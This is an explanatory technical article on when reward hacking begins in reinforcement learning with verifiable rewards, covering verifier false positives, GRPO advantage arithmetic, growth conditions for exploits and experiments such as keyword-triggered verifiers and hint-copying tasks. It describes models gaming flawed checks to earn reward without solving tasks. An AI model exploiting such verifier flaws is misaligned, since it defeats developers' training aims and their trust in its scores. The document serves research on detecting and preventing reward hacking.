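# How Verifier False Positives and Grader Flaws Affect When Reward Hacking Begins

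## What a verifier's false positives are and what counts as the start of hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained to maximise a score finds a way to raise the score without doing the task its designers had in mind. In language models, it arises notably during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training stage in which an automatic check, called a verifier, rewards each answer it accepts. The verifier may compare a final number with an answer key, run submitted code against a set of tests, or have a second language model judge the answer. Nearly every verifier in practical use accepts some wrong answers, and training can teach a model to produce them. How soon this happens depends on the verifier's errors, the model, and which event is counted as the start.

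### The training loop

RLVR repeats a short cycle, called a training step, hundreds or thousands of times. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses. In each step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and generates several responses to each, called rollouts, which differ because they are sampled randomly. The verifier scores every rollout, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. A weight update then makes high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the next step samples from the updated policy. The policy learns from comparisons among its own rollouts and is never shown an example answer, so training cannot directly reward a way of answering that the policy never samples.

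The comparison usually follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. If the G rollouts for one prompt earn rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers that of a rollout with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this number expresses only how a response compares with its peers on the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.

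GRPO calculates advantages from the verifier's rewards, whether or not the accepted answers are correct. It therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out in its survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. If the verifier accepts two rollouts in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts only one, that rollout's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of this size. On a task too hard for the policy, that rollout may well be a wrong answer that the verifier accepted by mistake. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

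The score the verifier gives is the proxy reward, and the score a perfect verifier would give is the true reward. This distinction predates RLVR. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) called a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect for reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human preferences. With more optimisation, the true score first rose and later fell.

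### Counting the errors

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Whether a response counts as wrong depends on the designers' aim. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning, which is a false positive only if the designers wanted valid reasoning rather than just a correct answer.

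Suppose a policy writes 20 responses to each of five tasks, and an expert then marks all 100 by hand. The counts below are invented.

| Task | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 32 | 4 | 8 | 56 |

The **false-positive rate** is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, here 8 of 64, or 12.5 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 4 of 36, or 11 percent. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index, a common summary of a verifier's quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term **hacked share** for the share of accepted responses that are wrong, here 8 of 40, or 20 percent. The **share of tasks on which some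 wrong answer passes** is two in five, or 40 percent. These figures all describe the same verifier and the same hundred responses.

The hacked share depends heavily on how good the policy is. Write c for the honest pass rate, meaning the share of rollouts that solve the task correctly (36 percent in the table), f for the false-positive rate and n for the false-negative rate. Then

hacked share = (1 − c)f / [(1 − c)f + c(1 − n)]

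If f is 5 percent and n is zero, the hacked share is 31 percent for a policy that answers correctly one time in ten and about half a percent for one that answers correctly nine times in ten. A drop in the hacked share during training may therefore mean only that the policy is getting better at the task.

A verifier's false-positive rate depends on the source of the responses it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68 percent of the wrong responses from a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. The same verifier therefore had a false-positive rate of 32 percent on the weak model's responses and 83 percent on the stronger model's.

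The share of tasks found to be hackable grows with the effort put into looking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by having language models write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4 percent of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8 percent did, on the same tests. Different behaviour need not be wrong, and only 21.8 percent of the tasks showed the difference on an input that the bug report describes. Rajan concludes that the rate depends on both the tests and the attacking model. The rate also leaves open how often an ordinary rollout, from a policy simply trying to solve the task, would pass because of the same flaw in the tests.

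The literature sometimes confuses these quantities. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) defines a task's "leakiness" as the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail a larger set, which is a hacked share. It also reports a pooled "FP rate" of 15.30 percent for the same suite. Gupta and Joshi restate that number as the share of bad programs that the original tests accept. Under Zhang's definition of leakiness, it appears to be the share of accepted programs that are bad. If so, it isn't comparable to a true false-positive rate of 15 percent.

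### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same error rates can err in different ways. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, the error is independent of the prompt and the response's content. For example, a verifier that accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.2 makes random errors. Its false-positive rate stays at 20 percent however the policy changes, because the content of a wrong answer doesn't affect its chance of being accepted.

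A systematic error recurs whenever the response has a certain property. For a false positive, that property is called the trigger. It might be a particular word, a number close to the right one, or a bug on inputs that the tests never try. Systematic errors can make the false-positive rate climb during training, because the policy can learn to produce the trigger. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers against a verifier that accepted approximately right answers, and its false-positive rate approached 100 percent by about step 50.

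Not every systematic false positive leads to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi call one exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An exploit is a way of answering that earns reward through the verifier's flaw and that the policy can repeat. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, never wrote the word during training, so it never earned reward through the flaw, and its run looked like one with a clean verifier. The same trigger ruined the training of two other models. Whether a false positive is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

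A trigger may also be hard for the policy to produce. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate stayed below 30 percent in most settings. It was higher for wide intervals and for an interval near the length that responses converge to under a clean verifier. How consistently the verifier rewards the trigger also matters. When the "python" flaw was active only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with no flaw. When the flaw was active 80 percent of the time, it delayed training substantially but did not cause the complete collapse seen when it was always active.

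### Three dates for the start of hacking

Researchers who write that hacking "began" at some step may mean any of several events. The earliest is discovery, when the policy first samples an exploit and the verifier rewards it. This can happen in a single rollout among thousands, so an observer who does not already know the trigger is unlikely to notice it.

A later candidate for the start of hacking is the step at which the exploit has spread past some threshold. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language-model judge and dated hacking from the first step at which both the excess reward and the frequency of the rewarded habit passed set levels. The word "onset" is best kept for this kind of event, and the criterion needs to be stated because it changes the date. In one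 of the paper's runs, different thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

In the third event, true reward falls while proxy reward rises, which matches Skalse's definition. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could observe this directly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* because they scored every rollout with both an exact verifier and the flawed one that supplied the reward. The policy learned to pad its responses when trained against one lenient verifier. The proxy reward finished at 0.940, while the true score on 96 held-out episodes fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

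This third event can lag well behind the spread of an exploit, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts and q the hacked share, and assume no false negatives. True reward is then p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues show that it falls while p rises when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses are accepted. If acceptance rises from 60 to 70 percent while the hacked share of accepted responses doubles from 10 to 20 percent, correct accepted responses still rise from 54 to 56 percent of all responses. If the hacked share rose to 30 percent instead, they would fall to 49 percent.

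We can compare the dates using a hypothetical run with 1,000 rollouts per step. All figures are percentages of rollouts, and the verifier again produces no false negatives.

| Step | Correct (true reward) | Exploit | Other accepted errors | All accepted (proxy reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| 40 | 38 | 0.1 | 4 | 42.1 |
| 120 | 50 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 160 | 53 | 10 | 4 | 67 |
| 200 | 55 | 20 | 4 | 79 |
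| 240 | 50 | 35 | 4 | 89 |
| 300 | 35 | 58 | 4 | 97 |

Discovery comes at step 40, when a single rollout first uses the exploit. Onset is at step 160 if the threshold is 10 percent of rollouts, and at step 200 if it is 20 percent. True reward peaks at step 200 and then declines. The proxy rises throughout, so none of these changes are visible in it. The hacked share is also a poor early warning. It is lower at step 120 (10.7 percent) than at step 0 (11.8 percent), even though discovery was 80 steps earlier, because correct answers have grown faster than use of the exploit up to that point.

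The last of these dates, when true reward starts to fall, sometimes never arrives. In the arithmetic runs with the verifier that accepted approximate answers, true reward levelled off far below the level reached with a clean verifier, but it did not fall. Anyone using a decline to date hacking would have recorded none, even though almost every wrong answer earned full reward. Dating a decline also requires an independent check of correctness, because Moya and colleagues prove that the training log of prompts, responses and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong.

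The column of other accepted errors stays at 4 percent from step 0, and a real training run showed a similarly steady rate. Zhang trained a small coding model with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises with about three tests each, and rescored the accepted programs with roughly a hundred further tests per exercise. Over 400 steps, the share of accepted programs that failed the further tests averaged 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, with no detectable trend. (Just under half of those programs were wrong; many of the others failed because of faults in the further tests.) The share could have grown, because in about 12 percent of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the further tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

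Accepted errors still did not become more common during training. On most exercises where a characteristic wrong output kept recurring, it already made up about the same share of accepted errors in untrained models. New 800-step runs with two other models also showed no growth, although only one model's runs had enough statistical power to rule out a slow rise. Hacking began at step 0 in all of these runs if it is dated from the first accepted error, but never began if the definition requires such errors to spread.

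## How much reward an exploit earns and when it outgrows correct answers

An exploit spreads if training raises its probability faster than that of competing answers. The verifier gives an exploit and a correct answer the same reward, so the verifier's flaw alone doesn't determine which grows faster. That also depends on how often the policy solves the task correctly, how common the exploit already is, and how similar the two kinds of answer are.

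### The advantage of a single exploit

Suppose one of eight rollouts for a prompt uses an exploit and the verifier accepts it. Its reward is 1 whatever the other seven do, but its advantage depends on them. If the verifier accepts k rollouts in a group of G, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each accepted rollout then has the advantage

A = (1 − k/G) / (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

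With k = 1, the exploit's advantage is 2.65, as calculated earlier for a lone accepted rollout. If four other rollouts are correct and accepted, k is 5 and the advantage drops to √(3/5), or about 0.77. Each correct rollout has the same advantage as the exploit, so together the four receive four-fifths of the group's total positive advantage. If the verifier accepts all eight rollouts, the exploit's advantage is zero.

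The same exploit earns more advantage on harder tasks, where the honest pass rate c is lower. If each of the other seven rollouts is correct with probability c and the verifier rejects the incorrect ones, the exploit's advantage, averaged over possible groups, is 2.35 when c is 5 percent, 0.93 when it is 50 percent and 0.23 when it is 90 percent, a tenfold difference between the hardest and easiest of these tasks.

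Hard tasks also give the policy little to learn from besides accepted errors. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group's total update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. It also shows that a group is "silent", meaning every advantage is zero, with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that the verifier accepts a rollout and G is the group size. With a perfect verifier and groups of eight, 66 percent of groups are silent at a 5 percent pass rate, nearly always because no rollout is correct, compared with fewer than 1 percent at a 50 percent pass rate. If the verifier accepts one error in a group with no correct rollouts, the update reinforces only that error.

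The size of the advantage also depends on the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this shrinks the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight nearly threefold, so the exploit's advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.875. The advantage of a lone correct answer on a hard prompt falls by the same amount, so the model learns both more slowly.

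Models may also try exploits more often when tasks are harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games that contained a hidden solution and an exploitable bug, and made each game harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most combinations of model and game, the models exploited the game more often as difficulty rose. Each combination had only ten games per difficulty level, and the experiment involved no training. It is therefore evidence about how often a model tries an exploit, but not about how strongly training reinforces the exploit, which depends on the advantage.

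### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

With no false negatives, the formula for the hacked share in the previous section reduces to

hacked share = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + c]

where f is the false-positive rate. If f is 5 percent, the hacked share is about 5 percent when the policy solves half its attempts, and about 49 percent when it solves one in twenty. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones among accepted responses once c falls below f/(1 + f), which is 4.8 percent here. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the honest pass rate drops to about the false-positive rate.

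An average over tasks can hide this. For example, if a policy solves half its training tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time, and f is 5 percent on all of them, the overall hacked share is about 5 percent. But the hacked share on the hard half is 49 percent, and those tasks account for nine-tenths of all accepted errors.

Wrong answers will not necessarily spread even when the hacked share is 49 percent. On the hard tasks, they supply nearly half of the accepted responses but also all of the rejected ones. The verifier accepts every correct answer and only one wrong answer in twenty, so a wrong answer has a negative advantage on average. Whether wrong answers spread depends on whether the accepted ones have something in common that the policy can learn to repeat.

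### If the errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the case in which accepted errors have nothing in common. Their model assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate f and rejects every kind of correct answer at the same rate n. Its central quantity is Youden's index,

J = 1 − f − n

which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers.

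Let w be the share of rollouts that are wrong, so that c = 1 − w. The verifier accepts a share p = (1 − n)(1 − w) + fw of rollouts, which simplifies to 1 − n − Jw. Rewards have standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the average advantages are

correct answers: (1 − n − p)/σ = Jw/σ

wrong answers: (f − p)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. If the policy has only two options, right and wrong, a single parameter can represent it: the log odds of a wrong answer. A training step changes this parameter by an amount proportional to −w(1 − w)J/σ, and w changes by w(1 − w) times that amount. With a learning rate η, the share of wrong answers follows

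dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Every factor other than J is positive while w lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise at positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but doesn't change the outcome. When J is 0.5, for example, reaching the same outcome takes roughly twice as many steps. Allowing for several kinds of right and wrong answer adds another positive factor to the equation, which leaves the direction unchanged. With a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, the share of wrong answers settles below its reference level if J is positive and above it if J is negative, without reaching 0 or 1.

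To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They scored each program with a test suite, then randomly flipped the verdict with set probabilities. After 1,410 steps, they measured accuracy on 594 other problems, averaging over five runs per setting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8 percent of these problems.

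| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The evidence is clear that learning changes direction at an index of zero. A verifier that accepted 70 percent of wrong programs still improved the model, while one slightly worse than chance nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The evidence that noise affects how fast a model learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate") is weaker, because the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Random-flip experiments by other groups mostly show slower learning too, though Gupta and Joshi list one model that collapsed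 at an index of 0.4.

The two rows with an index of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The σ in the equation is a better explanation for this than the late-training predictions that Rad and colleagues connect it to. Those predictions imply that false negatives should do more harm, because wrong answers should fade as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. At the untrained model's pass rate, the verifier with many false positives accepts about 74 percent of programs, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the one with many false negatives accepts about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives the second verifier a stronger signal early in training, when the model has most to learn.

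### Why an index near 1 gives no protection

The model assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. Real test suites violate this assumption because, as Zhang points out, a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. That program's acceptance rate is therefore 100 percent, however low the average for wrong programs is.

A verifier might accept all correct answers, plus wrong answers in one particular format, and reject everything else. If 1 percent of wrong answers use that format at first, the false-positive rate is 1 percent and J is 0.99, which is almost perfect under the random-error model. But a wrong answer in that format always earns the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group, so training makes both more likely at the expense of rejected answers.

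The outcome can be calculated for a policy with just three options on one prompt: a correct answer, the exploit and a rejected answer. Moya and colleagues use this case as an example. Each option has one parameter, and its probability is the exponential of that parameter divided by the sum of all three exponentials (a softmax). If c and h are the probabilities of the correct answer and the exploit, and p = c + h, following the gradient of expected reward gives

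d/dt ln(h/c) = (1 − p)(h − c)

The more common of the two accepted options gains on the other. The table shows how two policies change under this rule when they face the same verifier and differ only in how often they are correct at the start. All figures are percentages except J, in the last column.

| Policy and moment | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
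| First policy, start | 20 | 0.8 | 79.2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| First policy, 99% accepted | 98.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Second policy, start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Second policy, peak correctness | 5.7 | 54.2 | 40.1 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Second policy, 99% accepted | 1.4 | 97.6 | 1.0 | 99 | 0.01 |

The first policy learns the task and the exploit almost disappears. The second improves from 0.5 to 5.7 percent correct, then loses most of that gain as the exploit takes over. Its J stays positive throughout, even while correctness falls. J would be 0.99 for both policies if measured before training.

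The false-positive rate rises here because the policy learns to produce the trigger, as in the arithmetic runs of Egashira and colleagues. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift over time, but even a changing average can't show that one wrong answer always passes while many others never do.

Their model predicts that, among several kinds of correct answer, the most common one at the start eventually crowds out the others. The same applies to a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, because the update treats it like any other accepted answer. Suppose a policy is correct 10 percent of the time, spread evenly over twenty ways of solving the task, and uses an exploit 0.9 percent of the time. The exploit is more common than any single correct method (0.5 percent each), so in the model it eventually crowds them all out, even though correct answers outnumber it eleven to one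 at the start. This might take extremely long, because the training signal fades as the verifier comes to accept nearly all of the policy's answers.

### The condition for an exploit to gain on correct answers

In a real language model, responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. For example, a model that learns to write tidier code may produce more correct programs and also more incorrect programs that pass the tests. Moya and colleagues derive a growth condition that accounts for this. They assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives, and idealise training as a smooth path along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

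Let c be the probability of a correct response and h the probability of an accepted error. The acceptance rate is then p = c + h, and the hacked share is q = h/p. Let s_C, s_H and s_R be the gradients, with respect to the model's parameters, of the log probabilities of a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest.

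The log odds z = ln(h/c) rise exactly when the hacked share rises. Training moves the parameters along g, the gradient of p, so

dz/dt = (s_H − s_C) · g

The dot product is positive when the training direction raises the probability of accepted errors proportionally faster than that of correct responses. Two facts then determine g. It is the weighted sum of the directions for the two accepted kinds, p[(1 − q)s_C + q s_H]. And because all probabilities add up to 1, g also equals −(1 − p)s_R: raising acceptance is the same as lowering rejection. Adding (1 − p) times the first expression to p times the second gives

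g = p(1 − p)[s_C − s_R + q(s_H − s_C)]

Substituting this into the equation for z gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q|s_H − s_C|²]

The hacked share grows when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets **hack bias**. Accepted errors make up a fraction q of the responses that training reinforces, so they shift the update in their favour in proportion to q. Hack bias is never negative, and it is zero if the same parameter change raises both kinds of accepted response equally, because then training can't favour one over the other.

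The first term is **correctness-to-hack leakage**. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose that rejected programs often crash, correct programs occasionally crash, and programs that simply print the expected outputs never do. A model that learns to avoid crashes will then shift from rejected programs towards correct ones, but even more towards those that print the expected outputs. Leakage is negative if learning to produce correct responses instead of rejected ones also makes the model favour correct responses over accepted errors.

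Together the terms set a threshold. The exploit gains on correct responses when

q > −leakage / |s_H − s_C|²

For the three-option policy above, leakage is −1 and |s_H − s_C|² is 2, so the threshold is a hacked share of one half, which is why the more common accepted option won. With shared parameters, the threshold may be much lower, or leakage may be positive and the exploit may gain from any starting share. The threshold can also move during training because the three directions change with the policy. If the directions stay the same, a rising q strengthens hack bias, so an exploit's early gains tend to lead to further gains.

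*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related effect using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how a trait's average level changes under selection. In simulations with GRPO, the reward depended on an action's quality, and a separate trait became more common if it correlated positively with quality and rarer if it correlated negatively. Leakage works in a similar way, through a property that accepted responses happen to share.

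In these terms, the hacked share would hold steady, as it did in Zhang's coding runs, only if bias and leakage roughly cancelled. Zhang measured neither, so this is only one possible interpretation.

An exploit can gain on correct responses without reducing them. In terms of z, the earlier condition for true reward to fall while acceptance rises becomes

h · dz/dt > dp/dt

While an exploit is rare, h is small and this is hard to satisfy, even if the exploit is gaining quickly in relative terms.

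### Training runs that test the condition

Moya and colleagues first tested the condition in a contextual bandit, where the policy sees a prompt, picks one response from a fixed list and receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. Four shared parameters controlled all the choices. In every run, the verifier accepted two-thirds of responses at the start, and only the split of those accepted responses between correct responses and errors varied.

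| Initial hacked share | Correctness during training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from the start |
| 0.3 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.1 | Rises throughout the recorded interval |

Verifier reward rose in all three runs. The initial values fit the formula well. Leakage began at −1 and |s_H − s_C|² at 4, which puts the threshold at a hacked share of 0.25. The two runs that started above this threshold ended with falling correctness, unlike the one that started below it. In the run that began with a hacked share of 0.3, leakage stayed near −1 while hack bias grew, so the exploit kept gaining.

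In a second test, Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected responses, so that leakage began at +1, −1 or −3. At +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 it fell later, and at −3 it rose throughout. All three policies started with the same acceptance rate, the same accepted responses and a hacked share of 0.3, so measuring only the false-positive rate or the hacked share would not have distinguished them. The mistakes that the verifier correctly rejects can therefore affect when hacking harms performance, because they determine what the policy learns as it avoids them.

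Replacing the four-parameter policy with a small neural network gave the same three patterns for the initial shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These experiments used exact gradients over every possible response, which language-model training can't do. Using discrete steps instead of a smooth path changed the results by about 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested.

The final test trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with ordinary GRPO and sampled responses. Each prompt gave six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule that replaced each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer was the resulting string of twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint always earned full reward for a wrong answer.

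Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. In the main version, the last stage of this fine-tuning mixed them in proportions of 30, 30 and 40 percent. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt, or 320 responses in total. These are the averages on held-out test prompts over five runs:

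| | Before GRPO | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs moved in the same direction on all three measures. A second version, with 40 percent correct solutions, 40 percent copied hints and 20 percent rejected answers, ended with 98.8 percent of responses accepted and 0.5 percent correct. The model had clearly been able to solve some of the problems, but training removed almost all correct solutions from its answers.

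The speed of this collapse is weak evidence of how soon hacking would begin in an ordinary run, because the researchers designed the flaw, put the exploit in every prompt and taught the model to use it. The model had therefore learned the exploit before the first round, and more than half of accepted responses were already wrong. The experiment also can't separate growth due to hack bias from growth due to leakage, because changing the fine-tuning examples changes both the initial hacked share and the directions in which the model learns.

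To forecast a real run with this condition, we would need to estimate those directions separately for correct responses and accepted errors. That requires labels that distinguish the two, which the verifier can't supply because it accepts both. Moya and colleagues get such labels by auditing some of the accepted responses, which also lets them correct the training updates.

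## Why verifiers with the same false-positive rate lead to different results

Random and systematic errors can produce the same false-positive rate but reward a repeated mistake differently. Suppose the policy makes the same mistake, in the same words, a hundred times during training. A verifier that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers at random accepts it about 20 times, and a correct method is rewarded far more often over the same number of attempts. A verifier with a systematic flaw accepts the mistake every time if it contains whatever triggers the flaw, and never otherwise.

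### How much random error training can absorb

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises from MBPP, a collection of beginner problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They corrupted this reward by randomly turning passes into fails and fails into passes, drawing new errors each time a prompt came up. They then scored the trained models with the real tests on 90 other exercises.

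The experiment compared four patterns of error that differ in how many test results flip together. In every pattern, each test result had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the patterns had identical false-positive and false-negative rates. The table gives the best score each model reached. The pattern in the second row flips every result for all eight rollouts at once.

| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
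|---|---|---|
| None (clean verifier) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group of rollouts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| None (each result flips separately) | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affected individual rollouts or results lowered them by 3 to 4.6 points. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Plesner and colleagues have better data on whole-group flips at other rates. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of clean training at rates up to 20 percent, fell about two points below it at 30 percent, and did much worse from 40 percent. The uncertainty in these results is still larger than the losses. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval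 runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

Some algebra explains why whole-group flips do so little harm. A flip changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If A is a rollout's advantage under a clean verifier and p is the probability of a flip, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p at 20 percent, the average update still points in the right direction at 60 percent of its usual size. It vanishes only when p reaches 50 percent. (This leaves out two complications in the real runs: a fixed penalty for responses without a code block, and clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.)

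Flipping rewards separately for each rollout can create a training signal where there should be none. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1 and all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong. If the whole group flips, all eight rewards become 1, the advantages stay at zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If each rollout flips separately with a probability of 10 percent, 57 percent of such groups contain at least one accepted error. If only one error is accepted, its advantage is +2.65. The resulting updates favour no particular kind of mistake, so they tend to cancel over many prompts, but they add noise to training.

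Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) also flipped rewards for whole questions, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. With 40 percent of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It reached 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped. This is the collapse mentioned earlier, at a Youden's index of 0.4, where the random-error theory predicts only slower learning. A tolerance measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

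The Qwen result also needs caution because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, possibly because it had seen the problems before. A Qwen model can evidently improve on this benchmark without learning much from the reward. But Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards for half the questions were flipped, which suggests that the reward mattered in those runs.

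Plesner and colleagues also tested errors that were not drawn at random, by using a language model to predict whether each program would pass instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90 percent of the correct programs. The decline is consistent with the policy learning to exploit the smaller judge, but each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in how often they made errors as well as in which errors they made.

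### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues chose the pattern of errors themselves, so they could study it more directly. Their task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. They added errors to this verifier by rule, trained models against the flawed version and tracked the true reward throughout. The main runs trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

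They call training delayed if the true reward lags behind a clean run but ends up near it, plateaued if the true reward rises and then levels off at a lower value, and collapsed if it eventually falls. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved on one attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
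| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects a common way of formatting equations | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
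| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

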